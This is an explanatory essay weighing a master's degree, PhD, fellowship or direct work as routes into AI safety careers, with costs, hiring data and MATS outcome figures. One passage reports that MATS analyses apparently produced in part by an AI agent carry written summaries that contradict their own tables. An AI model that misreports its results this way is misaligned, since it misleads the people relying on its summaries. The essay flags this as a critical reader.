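# Master's degree, PhD or direct work as a way into an AI safety career

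## The jobs, the routes into them and what each route costs

AI safety is a small, young field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether from misuse or from systems pursuing aims that nobody intended. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that around 300 people (range 76 to 536) were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. The number has almost certainly grown since. MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship in Berkeley and London, alone counts 446 fellows over four years.

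AI safety doesn't require a particular qualification the way medicine requires a medical degree. Newcomers choose between a one- or two-year master's degree, a PhD, and no further study.

### The kinds of work

Technical researchers look for methods that make AI systems behave safely, or for ways to tell whether they do. Engineers build the software and run the experiments that this research depends on. People in governance and policy work on laws, standards and company commitments, and on the institutions that enforce them. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists governance and policy as a separate career path from technical research. 80,000 Hours also notes that people who start in technical work may be able to move into governance later, where most of their colleagues lack technical training and industry experience.

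Technical research ranges from experiments on existing models (empirical work) to mathematics and careful reasoning about systems that do not exist yet (theoretical work). There are far fewer jobs in theory. The distinction between leading research and contributing to it matters most when deciding whether to get a degree. A research lead generates and selects research ideas, decides how to respond to results, and often manages a team. This requires theoretical understanding and "research taste", a sense for which questions are worth pursuing. A research contributor works on an agenda someone else has set. In empirical work, contributors are often engineers and need to be very good programmers. According to 80,000 Hours, the boundary between the two roles is blurring at some large AI companies.

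Three routes do not involve a degree. Direct work means taking a job or funded project in AI safety without first doing a further degree. A fellowship is a funded programme of weeks or months in which a newcomer does safety research or policy work under a mentor. Self-study means learning independently, usually with a free online curriculum.

### Lengths and prices

Universities and public funders publish most of the relevant costs. The University of Oxford's *Course Information Sheet for entry in 2025-26* (2024) gives fees and living costs for its MSc in Advanced Computer Science, and Imperial College London lists 2026 fees for its MSc in Applied Machine Learning. For PhDs, *Guidance for training grant holders*, from the UK's national research funder, UKRI, gives the minimum stipend on its grants. *Research Council funding*, a page from the British graduate careers service Prospects, gives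 the length of those grants. In the US, the equivalent information comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which awards graduate research fellowships.

| Route | Length | Money | What a person leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year UK master's | 11–12 months | Fees at the University of Oxford in 2025–26: £17,900 home, £41,250 overseas. At Imperial College London in 2026: £24,600 home, £46,000 overseas. Living costs come on top | A degree and a dissertation |
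| Two-year master's elsewhere | 2 years | Fees differ widely by country and university; two years of living costs | A degree, with more time for research |
| PhD | 3–4 years of funding in the UK, according to Prospects; 4–6 years is the usual length, according to 80,000 Hours; some take longer | UKRI minimum of £21,805 a year in 2026–27; NSF pays $37,000 a year for three years | A doctorate, usually some publications, and practice at running a research agenda |
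| Fellowship | 12 weeks at MATS in summer 2026, with a further 6–12 months for about 75% of fellows | $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel | A research project and a mentor who has seen the work; no degree |
| Self-study | Up to the learner | Free materials, no income | Skills and public code; no credential |

Fees make up only about half the cost of a UK master's for a home student. The University of Oxford estimates a single student's living costs at £1,425 to £2,035 a month. With the 2025–26 fee added, the total for twelve months is £35,000 to £42,320 for a home student and £58,350 to £65,670 for an overseas one. For the next intake, in October 2027, the university suggests allowing for living costs to rise by 4% a year, which would bring them to roughly £18,500 to £26,400 for the year, not counting any increase in fees. The University of Cambridge's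 *Funding* page for its machine learning master's lists government postgraduate loans and Martingale Foundation scholarships for UK residents, though winning a scholarship does not guarantee a place on the course.

The fee pays mostly for teaching. On the University of Oxford's *MSc in Advanced Computer Science*, students take at least six modules over two terms and write a dissertation in the third. According to the earlier course sheet, a typical week has eight hours of lectures, three of classes, four of practicals and twenty of independent study. According to the same sheet, students get an academic adviser when they arrive but agree on a thesis supervisor only in the third term, and the department cannot always give them the one they want. A student who picks the course to work with a particular safety researcher may therefore end up with a different supervisor.

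The University of Cambridge offers an 11-month MPhil in Machine Learning and Machine Intelligence, with five pathways that range from machine learning to robotics and biological learning. The university's *Indicative Course Structure* lists five core modules that every student takes: an introduction to machine learning, speech recognition, deep learning, probabilistic machine learning and ethics. The machine learning pathway adds advanced machine learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), and students fill the remaining space with optional modules and one elective. They start the research project in March, at the end of the second term, and have about five months for it.

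Both "one-year" master's courses take nearly two years from the decision to apply. Applications for October 2027 close on 8 December 2026 at the University of Cambridge and on 6 January 2027 at the University of Oxford, so somebody who decides in December 2026 finishes in the late summer or autumn of 2028. MATS closed applications for its summer 2026 programme on 18 January, and the first twelve weeks were due to end in August, about seven months later.

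PhD applications also tend to close around December. A student on a one-year master's who wants to go straight on to a PhD therefore has to apply about ten weeks after arriving, before the research project has begun and before any supervisor has seen much of their work. A two-year master's, common in continental Europe and North America, avoids this problem because the student can apply in the second year with research to show. However, it adds a year of rent and delays starting work by a year.

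Funded PhD students receive a stipend, though not a generous one. The UKRI minimum has risen by 40% in five years, from £15,609 in 2021–22 to £21,805 in 2026–27, and Prospects lists £23,805 for students in London. The 2025–26 minimum of £20,780 was almost exactly the midpoint of the University of Oxford's estimated range for a student's living costs that year, so a funded student in an expensive British city roughly breaks even. The grant also covers tuition, but only at the home rate of £5,238, so an overseas student needs the university or somebody else to make up the difference.

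In the US, an NSF fellow receives $37,000 a year, and the university receives another $16,000 in place of tuition and fees. The fellowship covers three years of a degree that will probably take longer. The NSF expects to make about 1,500 awards across all the fields it funds. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into a top-20 machine learning PhD programme probably requires something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Getting those papers and the references may well add a year or two as a research assistant before the PhD.

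A fellowship pays much more per week than a doctorate. The MATS stipend works out at $1,250 a week plus housing and meals, while an NSF fellow gets about $710 a week and pays rent out of it. MATS fellows also get a research manager and a computing budget, which matters because experiments on models are expensive. Most stay beyond the initial twelve weeks, and with the extension the typical fellow spends nine to fifteen months on funded research, about as long as a British master's degree takes. People of any nationality are eligible, whereas the University of Oxford charges overseas students more than twice the home fee. The fellowship is easily the better choice on price alone, but it is hard to get into.

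Self-study has no admissions process. The best-known curriculum for safety engineering is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which 80,000 Hours recommends as a strong foundation for empirical work. The usual next step is to replicate published papers and put the code online, where employers can inspect it. 80,000 Hours suggests getting feedback on the choice of paper before spending more than about 100 hours on one, and warns that many people find learning alone tough because they have so little structure and mentorship. The materials are free, and a person with a job can work through them in the evenings, but a person without one has to live on savings while studying.

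The largest cost of graduate study is lost pay. As a rough guide to what technical safety researchers earn, 80,000 Hours uses the median salary of a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area, which was $222,000 in 2020. Compared with that salary, a year on an NSF stipend means $185,000 less pay. Few new graduates could get a job at the Bay Area median, so most people would lose much less. The figure may be about right for an experienced engineer considering a return to university.

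### How the standard advice changed

In the older version of its advice on technical safety careers, the nonprofit said the first step was usually a PhD in machine learning at a good university. It said people could enter the field without one, but academic centres and DeepMind, which had a large share of the best positions, were likely to require it for research roles. People who preferred engineering could skip the PhD and either take a master's or train in industry.

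80,000 Hours now bases its advice on the job a person wants. It still calls a PhD "practically the default" for people who want to become research leads, though they can also start as contributors and move up. Many other technical roles do not require a PhD, and even where one would help a contributor, working as a software or machine learning engineer is often a better way to build the same skills. 80,000 Hours says strong software engineers could apply for empirical contributor roles right now, even without a machine learning background.

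In place of a degree, the guide gives two rough tests of readiness from employers, neither of which includes a qualification. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview engineers who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to hear from anyone who could, in a few weeks, write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

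The advice has barely changed for people set on leading research, since 80,000 Hours still reports that the vast majority of leads have PhDs. For everyone else, a PhD used to be the default and now needs a special reason. Parts of the guide are dated, including a salary figure from 2020 and a passage about hiring at one theory group in 2023. The guide is therefore better evidence of what experienced advisers recommend than of what employers are asking for at the end of 2026.

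Advice about the master's degree has changed too, though this has drawn much less notice. The older advice treated it as a way into engineering. In its current guide, 80,000 Hours presents it as one way to gain research experience before applying for a PhD, with two reservations: it should be a research master's, because most machine learning master's degrees mainly prepare people for industry, and an internship in a research group would be better still. The two British courses are borderline by that standard, because each consists largely of taught modules, with a research project at the end. The University of Cambridge does count preparation for doctoral study among its course's aims, and it normally expects an overall mark of 70% from students who want to continue to a PhD there.

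## The case for a PhD

The most developed argument for a PhD in this field is *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by the researcher Adam Gleave with Ortega and McGowan, which mainly presents Gleave's opinions. Gleave thinks a PhD should be the default for people who want to become research leads, but doesn't recommend one to most people who want to work on AI safety. Somebody who wants to be an excellent research engineer will learn faster on a good engineering team. A PhD is also of limited use in communications, project management, operations or field building (bringing new people into the field and supporting them).

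### How the argument runs

Gleave considers the shortage of people who can develop a compelling new research agenda one of the field's key bottlenecks, though engineers, managers and founders are also in demand. This is partly because people who can develop such agendas can train others to do the same. Gleave acknowledges that this view might be wrong. If today's approaches to safety are more or less sufficient, the field mainly needs people to implement and scale them.

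An experienced mentor helps students learn faster to tell good ideas from bad ones. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so a person who learns only from results gets about ten lessons in five years. A mentor can tell at once how promising an idea looks, so a student who brings one idea a week gets around 250 assessments in that time, with the reasoning behind each. Gleave also advises students to practise predicting what other professors, postdocs and senior students would think. At some point students will start to disagree with their adviser, which Gleave takes as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

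This only works if mentors judge ideas well. As a rough check, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals that an AI model had written. Before any discussion, one researcher's preferences matched another's 53% of the time, not far above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had talked in pairs, counting only judgements they held with strong confidence. It reached 77% for proposals with clearly different scores. Many of the proposals answered the same question and may have been close in quality, so a mentor is probably better than this at spotting a hopeless idea. Even so, one adviser's weekly verdict is noisy, and learning from many researchers, as Gleave advises, looks more important than meeting often.

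Finally, a good PhD provides better mentoring than the alternatives. Independent researchers usually work alone. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that comments on a document every three months aren't enough. A lack of mentoring does less harm in areas such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, where experiments produce results quickly. Research contributors at companies have managers, but the managers often set the research agenda. Safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas too, and fairly junior staff. A PhD student has an adviser who benefits when the student does well, several years of funding, and enough freedom to try two or more risky agendas.

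Commenters on the post disputed the comparison. One guessed that five years as a research engineer teaches research skills about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better. Another took the growing list of MATS mentors as a sign that mentoring is easier to find than Gleave suggests, though a third replied that those mentorships last months rather than years. Nobody in the exchange offered data. Gleave accepts that the quality of the particular employer or programme matters more than whether it is a job or a PhD, and says an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety.

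### Will research leads still be scarce?

Someone who applies in December 2026 would start a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 and finish in 2032. The shortage has to last until then, and AI systems have begun to do part of a research lead's job.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models a research problem and let them design experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. The same separate coding agent did the programming in every run. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts tried each of the eight tasks, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

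The efficiency of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times that bar, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed so much between tasks, but even its lower end is above the best human. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. OpenAI's o1, a leading model of late 2024, scored 0.07 on the same scale. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

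TasteVal covers only two parts of a research lead's work, responding to results and choosing experiments, within a problem that somebody else has chosen. It also gives the models a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They found no submission with a component that was new to the literature, but this is weak evidence of a human advantage because it was also true of the experts' submissions.

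Models do worse at choosing what to work on. In Baig and colleagues' comparison of safety proposals, the best model picked the proposal researchers preferred 60% of the time, while other researchers picked it 77% of the time. The comparison used only 92 pairs, so the model's figure could be off by about ten points. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

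The scarcity premise still holds for now, but more narrowly. Judgement about which problems deserve the effort remains scarce, so a student who starts now should not spend five years learning to design experiments for problems that somebody else chose. Nobody knows whether that judgement will still be scarce in 2032, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Cheap, competent experimenters also weaken the second step of Gleave's argument, since an independent researcher who once waited six months for a result may now wait a few weeks.

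### What a PhD teaches

The sharpest critic in the comments on Gleave's post wrote that many PhDs make people worse researchers by teaching bad methods of inference and a writing style meant to sound clever, sometimes rewarding fraud, and encouraging people to be possessive about ideas. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD without an honest and capable adviser.

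Gleave agreed that such labs exist and that applicants should avoid them, by reading an adviser's work closely and asking current students hard questions. But Gleave rejected the conclusion, because PhD students learn some simple habits even under a mediocre adviser. They learn to compare a new method with a baseline (a simple existing method), repeat a run with different random seeds in case the first result was luck, and report confidence intervals. Gleave often finds these habits missing from the work of AI safety researchers who have neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring.

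Research habits do matter. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that, while one of the best models rarely repeated a run with a new seed. But a person can learn to do this in a few weeks, so it is a poor reason to spend five years on a PhD. Gleave also says that most people with flawed advisers became fine researchers, but concedes that the admissions process may explain much of this.

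Gleave concedes more about safety. A PhD trains people to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety. Unless other people in the department care about that question, students have to learn this elsewhere, for example at safety conferences, in a shared office with safety researchers or on an internship. A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience was harsher, and estimated that students spend under 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes.

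Yong Zheng-Xin's job search shows how a mismatch between PhD research and the intended field can delay a move into AI safety. *Surprising lessons from my research scientist job search* (Yong, 2026) describes how Yong, then a fifth-year PhD student at Brown University, applied for both multilingual AI and AI safety positions in autumn 2025. Most of the resulting opportunities were in multilingual work or post-training (the later stages of training a model), because Yong had published little on core safety topics. Yong turned down the existing offers, postponed graduation to 2027 and joined the Astra Fellowship to move into safety. Yong restarted the search in mid-May 2026 and had exciting offers by mid-June.

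A doctorate from a good university did not by itself get Yong into safety work, which came only after a fellowship of a few months. This is one case, and Yong might eventually have received safety offers without the fellowship. Yong also reports that only one or two papers mattered in the search. If that holds more widely, a student in an ordinary machine learning group could solve much of the problem by writing one or two good safety papers before applying. In *job diary* (2026), another student, due to graduate in May 2026, describes the search for alignment work as "super challenging" and stresses how much safety research depends on engineering skill.

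### Mental health

Some people rule out a PhD because they expect it to make them miserable. The best evidence on this is *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2024), which uses medical records to follow 20,085 people who started a PhD in Sweden between 2006 and 2017. For each year, it records who collected a prescription for antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs or sedatives. It compares the same people before and after starting, and its control group is master's graduates of the same gender, age and field who never began a PhD.

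Before the PhD, the two groups used medication at similar rates. By the fifth year, use among the PhD students had risen by 39.5%, or 2.5 percentage points. It then fell, around the time most students finish, but was still above its pre-PhD level seven to ten years after the start. For comparison, the sudden death of a parent raised use by 28%, and that effect was gone by the second year. The journal version, *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (2025), reports the same 40% rise, but its abstract describes a "relationship", while the earlier version's abstract described an impact.

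*PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) also uses Swedish records. It found that 6.7% of PhD students were diagnosed with or treated for depression in a given year, against 5.6% of other master's graduates. Surveys had found depressive symptoms in 24% of PhD students. The harm looks real but much smaller than the surveys suggest. It may be worse elsewhere, since Swedish PhD students are university employees with strong labour rights.

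The average also hides large differences. Bergvall and colleagues found that students who had taken psychiatric medication in the past, but not in the year before the PhD, were 2.84 times as likely to need it during the PhD as students with no such history. Women were 1.67 times as likely as men to need it.

Gleave answers that much of the strain comes from open-ended research, and that independent researchers and staff at some safety nonprofits may do just as badly. The Swedish studies can't test this impression, because their control groups are master's graduates in general rather than people doing research outside universities. People at high risk should seriously consider Gleave's other suggestion, to choose an adviser very carefully or look for a more structured job.

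### Five years out of how many?

Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, and accepts that this looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely to arrive sooner. If safety work will matter for another T years and each year of direct work is worth 1, starting now yields a total of T. Training for five years first leaves T − 5 years of work, so each of those years has to be worth T/(T − 5) to break even.

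That gives the PhD years no value, which is too low for a student who does safety research throughout. If a PhD year counts for half a year of direct work, the five years contribute the equivalent of 2.5 years and the break-even value falls to (T − 2.5)/(T − 5).

| Years left | PhD years count for nothing | PhD years count for half |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 10 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
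| 15 | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |

One commenter under Gleave's post thought a PhD could plausibly triple the quality of someone's research, since a few researchers produce far more than the rest. Nobody has measured this. A tripling would exceed every figure in the table except the 3.5.

The table also assumes that people know how many years are left. In early 2023 an adviser at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, disputed this assumption in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence on the prediction site Metaculus was then July 2027, about four and a half years away. A six-year PhD would be pointless if that date were certain, but the forecast also gave a 41% chance of arrival after January 2029. After excluding a 9% chance that the milestone had already passed, the adviser calculated that a career delayed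 by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The PhD would therefore be worthwhile if it made later work a little more than twice as valuable.

The adviser mainly argued that personal fit matters more than the median. PhDs vary greatly in how supportive the supervisor is, how closely the group works together and whether the job a person wants afterwards calls for a doctorate. Many people shouldn't do a PhD on any timeline.

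A commenter replied that the calculation undervalues early work. If the field is still growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrives, work is worth 10–20% more for each year earlier it is done. With ten years left and PhD years counted at zero, this raises the break-even figure from 2 to between 2.6 and 3.5. The adviser answered that a PhD removes a person's most junior years, which are the least productive, and that research leads may become more valuable as more newcomers who need direction join the field.

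Fit with an adviser probably matters more than a safety-related topic for someone who expects to have ten or fifteen years, because a good adviser could easily make their later work 1.5 or 2 times as valuable as a bad one would. The argument is much less convincing for someone who expects seven. Spending five of those years on a topic unrelated to safety would be worthwhile only if it made their later work 3.5 times as valuable, and very few people have good reason to expect that.

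### Applying now and leaving early

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, argues roughly that uncertainty about timelines is a better reason to apply for a PhD than to enrol in one. It was written for people who had finished a programme such as MATS or ARENA and had no firm plans. Safety jobs are competitive and grants for independent research are unpredictable, so an offer of several funded years makes a good backup. Anyone who missed the December application round had to wait another year. An applicant can look for something better in the months before the PhD starts, then decide whether to enrol.

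According to the post, applying takes a few days to a few weeks of work and costs about $80 per application. The hard part is getting strong letters of reference, which come from established researchers who have supervised the applicant. One commenter put the acceptance rate at Britain's centres for doctoral training in AI at around 10%. The post advises against doing an unfunded PhD.

Students can also leave partway if a better job turns up, so they risk five years at most. Leaving is much quicker than getting in. If a PhD year is worth half a year of direct work, as assumed above, somebody who quits after two years has given up one year of direct work. According to the post, quitting may upset the adviser and harm the wider safety community, presumably because professors would be warier of accepting other safety-minded applicants.

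Leaving a PhD early also has a less obvious drawback. Gleave and colleagues suggest that students spend the first year or two improving their execution, often on other people's ideas, and only then move to their own. A student who leaves after two years has therefore had the training that a good engineering job also provides, but has missed most of the practice at leading research that justified the PhD.

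## The case for going straight to work

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues for skipping the doctorate and looking for a job straight away. It comes from a researcher who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany. The researcher calls the arguments "somewhat hot takes" and is less confident that they apply in other countries.

### The argument

The central claim is that employers want evidence that somebody can do good work, and that a PhD is only one way to provide it. The researcher describes machine learning and AI safety as "very non-credentialist". The heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees, which shows that this route is possible but not that it is common.

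Jobs also tend to provide quicker feedback. A PhD student may meet only once a week with a supervisor who isn't an expert in the student's topic, and may wait months or years to learn whether a project worked. Employees at a company or nonprofit usually check in with a manager more often and can learn from teammates. Gleave's case for a PhD also depends on close mentoring, so the disagreement is mostly about where to find it. The researcher concedes that a great mentor matters more than the kind of institution.

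People inside a company learn right away what safety problems come up and what evidence would persuade decision-makers. The researcher complains that academics often "stare at a wall, invent a problem", convince themselves it matters and spend years on it. The researcher thinks most papers have no effect on the world, but makes an exception for fundamental research because nobody expects it to be useful immediately. University groups also have less computing power and no inside access to the most advanced models. In the comments, the researcher called this a "medium-sized deal". A student can test an idea on a small model, but somebody with a larger budget then has to like the result enough to try it at scale.

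A PhD also takes three to seven years, depending on the country. Students are free to leave, but the researcher thinks many who should leave don't, because quitting feels like failure. Before starting, the researcher had planned to reconsider partway through, which made it easier to leave. Any student can do the same, so the lock-in seems a weaker objection to a PhD than its length suggests.

The case is weakest for people without a job offer. The researcher admits that mid- to high-ranked PhD programmes are often easier to get into than safety organisations, and that a PhD may be the best option for people those organisations have rejected. One commenter went further and advised anyone who wants to do research to take a PhD place if they can get one, because it is the easiest research funding to get without a doctorate and they can still attend fellowships along the way. A research engineer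 who ranks fellowships first and degrees second still tells newcomers to expect about a year of study and job hunting.

### What employers ask for

Judging by most of their adverts for engineers, employers care little about degrees. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and an Anthropic advert for its Alignment Science team has a similar requirement. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists skills and past work instead in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, as does METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is open to people who have never worked on safety.

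PhDs come up mainly in job adverts for scientists, such as OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*; Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Alignment* and *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026); and *Research Scientist* at the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. OpenAI's *Researcher* advert for robustness and safety training has the strictest wording.

| Employer and post | Degree line | Other requirements or preferences |
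|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | Bachelor's degree in computer science or software engineering, "or equivalent practical experience" | 3 years in software or machine learning |
| Anthropic, alignment science | "at least a Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience" | No need for "Formal certifications or education credentials" |
| OpenAI, agent safety | None | "demonstrated strength" in research engineering or similar work |
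| AI Security Institute, engineer or scientist | None | "A demonstrated track record of relevant, high-quality work" |
| METR, evaluation execution | None among the required skills | Software engineering, speed, attention to detail |
| OpenAI, alignment | "PhD or equivalent experience in research" | Strong engineering skills |
| Google DeepMind, research scientist | "PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience" | Alignment research experience an advantage |
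| DeepMind, senior staff scientist | "PhD in Computer Science, a related field, or equivalent practical experience" | 6 years' experience and at least one publication |
| FAR.AI, *Research Scientist* | "PhD or several years research experience" | "unconventional backgrounds" welcome |
| OpenAI, robustness | "Ph.D. or other degree" | 4 or more years in AI safety |

None of these employers insists on a PhD, so the hiring claim is right about who may apply. It's harder to say who gets the job, because "equivalent experience" can mean almost anything and the adverts don't show how many people are hired on that basis. The stated requirements also differ between roles that contribute to research and roles that lead it. Google DeepMind's starting point is a bachelor's degree for engineers and a PhD for scientists.

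New graduates with a bachelor's degree don't have the three years of experience that Google DeepMind asks for, or OpenAI's four. For them, going straight to work usually means taking a software job or a fellowship first. METR looks like one of the better options for people with skill but no credentials, because it tests candidates directly. According to METR's *Careers* page, its hiring process usually includes some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and a paid in-person trial of about two days.

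The field also has its own credentials. The AI Security Institute considers training "such as through the MATS program" useful for a research scientist, but doesn't require it.

Evidence about who works in the field is older and more limited. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, written around 2022, draws on interviews with eleven people. Three had dropped out of PhDs, and almost all the others had finished one or were still doing one. The write-up cautions that the sample wasn't random and included only people who had succeeded. In reply, a commenter used staff pages and LinkedIn profiles to count how many research staff at three safety nonprofits had started a PhD. The figures were one in eight at Redwood Research, five in eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half at the Alignment Research Center. The commenter thought these proportions might be unusually low for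 the field.

Both counts are tiny, and both include people who started a PhD without finishing. MATS surveyed a somewhat larger sample in 2024. Of the 72 former fellows who reported their highest degree, 40% had a bachelor's, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. Some of those without a PhD were partway through one. A PhD was clearly common but not universal in the field around 2022.

### Getting into a fellowship

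People without experience usually enter the field through a fellowship, and the largest, MATS, has become much harder to get into. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 got offers, or roughly 5.5%.

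The 2026 figures come from MATS (2026), a website of 31 short analyses generated on 10 May from the fellowship's internal records. The site lists no author. Its notes mention a "Sanyu-side AI labeling step", where "Sanyu" may be whoever ran the project. One note ends "Saved to project memory", which suggests an AI agent did much of the work. The tables are informative, but several of the written summaries contradict them.

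MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows in its table that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% in the sixth cohort to 35% in the ninth, while the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28%. Over that period, applicants without a graduate degree were competing against more and more people who had one. The summary describes the opposite trend, with the bachelor's share growing and the doctoral share shrinking modestly. The table lists a doctoral share of only 8% for the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, but the shares for that cohort add up to only 75%. The bachelor's and master's shares hardly moved, so the missing quarter probably includes most of the doctorates.

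But degrees don't necessarily predict who does well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers 179 fellows in three cohorts and tests education level as a predictor of mentors' ratings, along with a coding test and reviewers' scores. Together, the predictors explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three cohorts' ratings, respectively. The summary says under 25%, which is wrong for two of the cohorts. No feature, including education, was a strong predictor in all three.

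Each cohort had fewer than 70 fellows in the analysis, but the more basic problem is that only people who got in have ratings. Fellows whom mentors accepted without a doctorate presumably had other strengths, which would hide any advantage that a doctorate brings. The same reasoning applies to the coding test, which MATS found predicted admission well but was useless for predicting mentors' ratings. The data therefore can't settle whether a degree would make a given person a better fellow.

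Evidence of earlier work is a better signal. Reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record were the most consistent signal across cohorts. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation made it onto at least one research group's ranked list, the last step before an offer, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Such referees mostly vouch for people who have already done some safety work, so the reference itself may explain little of the difference. A newcomer could still reasonably prefer a small project with somebody in the field to another general course.

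Rejection is common and not very informative. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before. Even people who know junior researchers find it difficult to judge them. One senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior safety researchers and found that the two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

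### Do fellowships lead to jobs?

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded safety startups. The announcement doesn't define "work directly" or explain how MATS counted. The corresponding figure in the 2024 survey was 78%, made up of 49% who had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% who were doing independent research. Some independent researchers live from one short grant to the next, and one respondent found that too stressful to continue.

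Only 46% of alumni answered that survey, and people with good news are more likely to reply (opt-in bias). If none of the non-respondents worked in safety, the true share would be 36%. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the true share depends heavily on the people who didn't reply.

A later survey, from 2025, has the same weakness. Of the 123 MATS alumni who responded, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The written summary ranks skill below connections, although skill was the most common answer. The CV, connections and references together outnumber skill, but some respondents gave more than one answer. The survey's employment table is best ignored, because it puts 94% of one cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% of the same cohort at frontier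 labs.

Even a perfect response rate would not remove the selection effect. MATS accepts about one applicant in eighteen, and many of those it accepts would have done well without it. If 60% of fellows would have found safety work anyway, an 80% placement rate would mean that the programme made the difference for 20% of fellows. Nobody knows whether the right number is 60%, 30% or 75%. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined probably had other ways into the field.

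In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters checked the published evidence from 17 programmes. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. One large course provider advertised that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months but did not define the term.

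Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme exists mainly to get strong people into safety careers sooner, whether or not they would have got there eventually. He also argued that the best fellows would have taken a full-time safety job if they could have got one. That is probably true of the summer they applied, but it doesn't show that they would still have been without a safety job a year later.

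Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed. Applicants on either side of the cutoff are probably about equally able, so a later gap between them would mostly reflect the programme. Application scores already exist, and employment is often visible on LinkedIn. Single cohorts are too small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. A commenter who has selected participants for another programme objected that that programme is run mainly for the best three people in each cohort, who are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters, replying to someone else with a similar worry, argued that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The result near the cutoff is the useful one for an ordinary applicant.

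The largest set of career histories comes from Christopher Clay, who went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine technical, policy and journalism programmes. About 21% had done more than one fellowship, and 11% had gone on to another one afterwards. At MATS 7% went on to another fellowship, compared with 20% at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. For some people, going straight to work means several short funded posts in a row. The profiles don't show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Clay asked this publicly, but as far as Thomas-Walters knows, nobody has tried to find out.

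### A crowded entrance

People who finish a fellowship still face competition for jobs. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes in 2026. That is several times as many people as worked in the whole technical field in 2022, so even after rapid growth the field probably can't hire most of them. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who build up the field. Hiring managers describe hundreds of applications for a single post, including 670 for one special projects role, yet some posts stay open for months.

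Strong engineers are in a better position than junior researchers. OpenAI is offering $380,000 to $500,000 a year for an agent safety post that requires no safety background, which suggests that it can't find enough suitable people already in the field. An experienced engineer should probably apply for jobs like this before considering a fellowship, let alone a degree.

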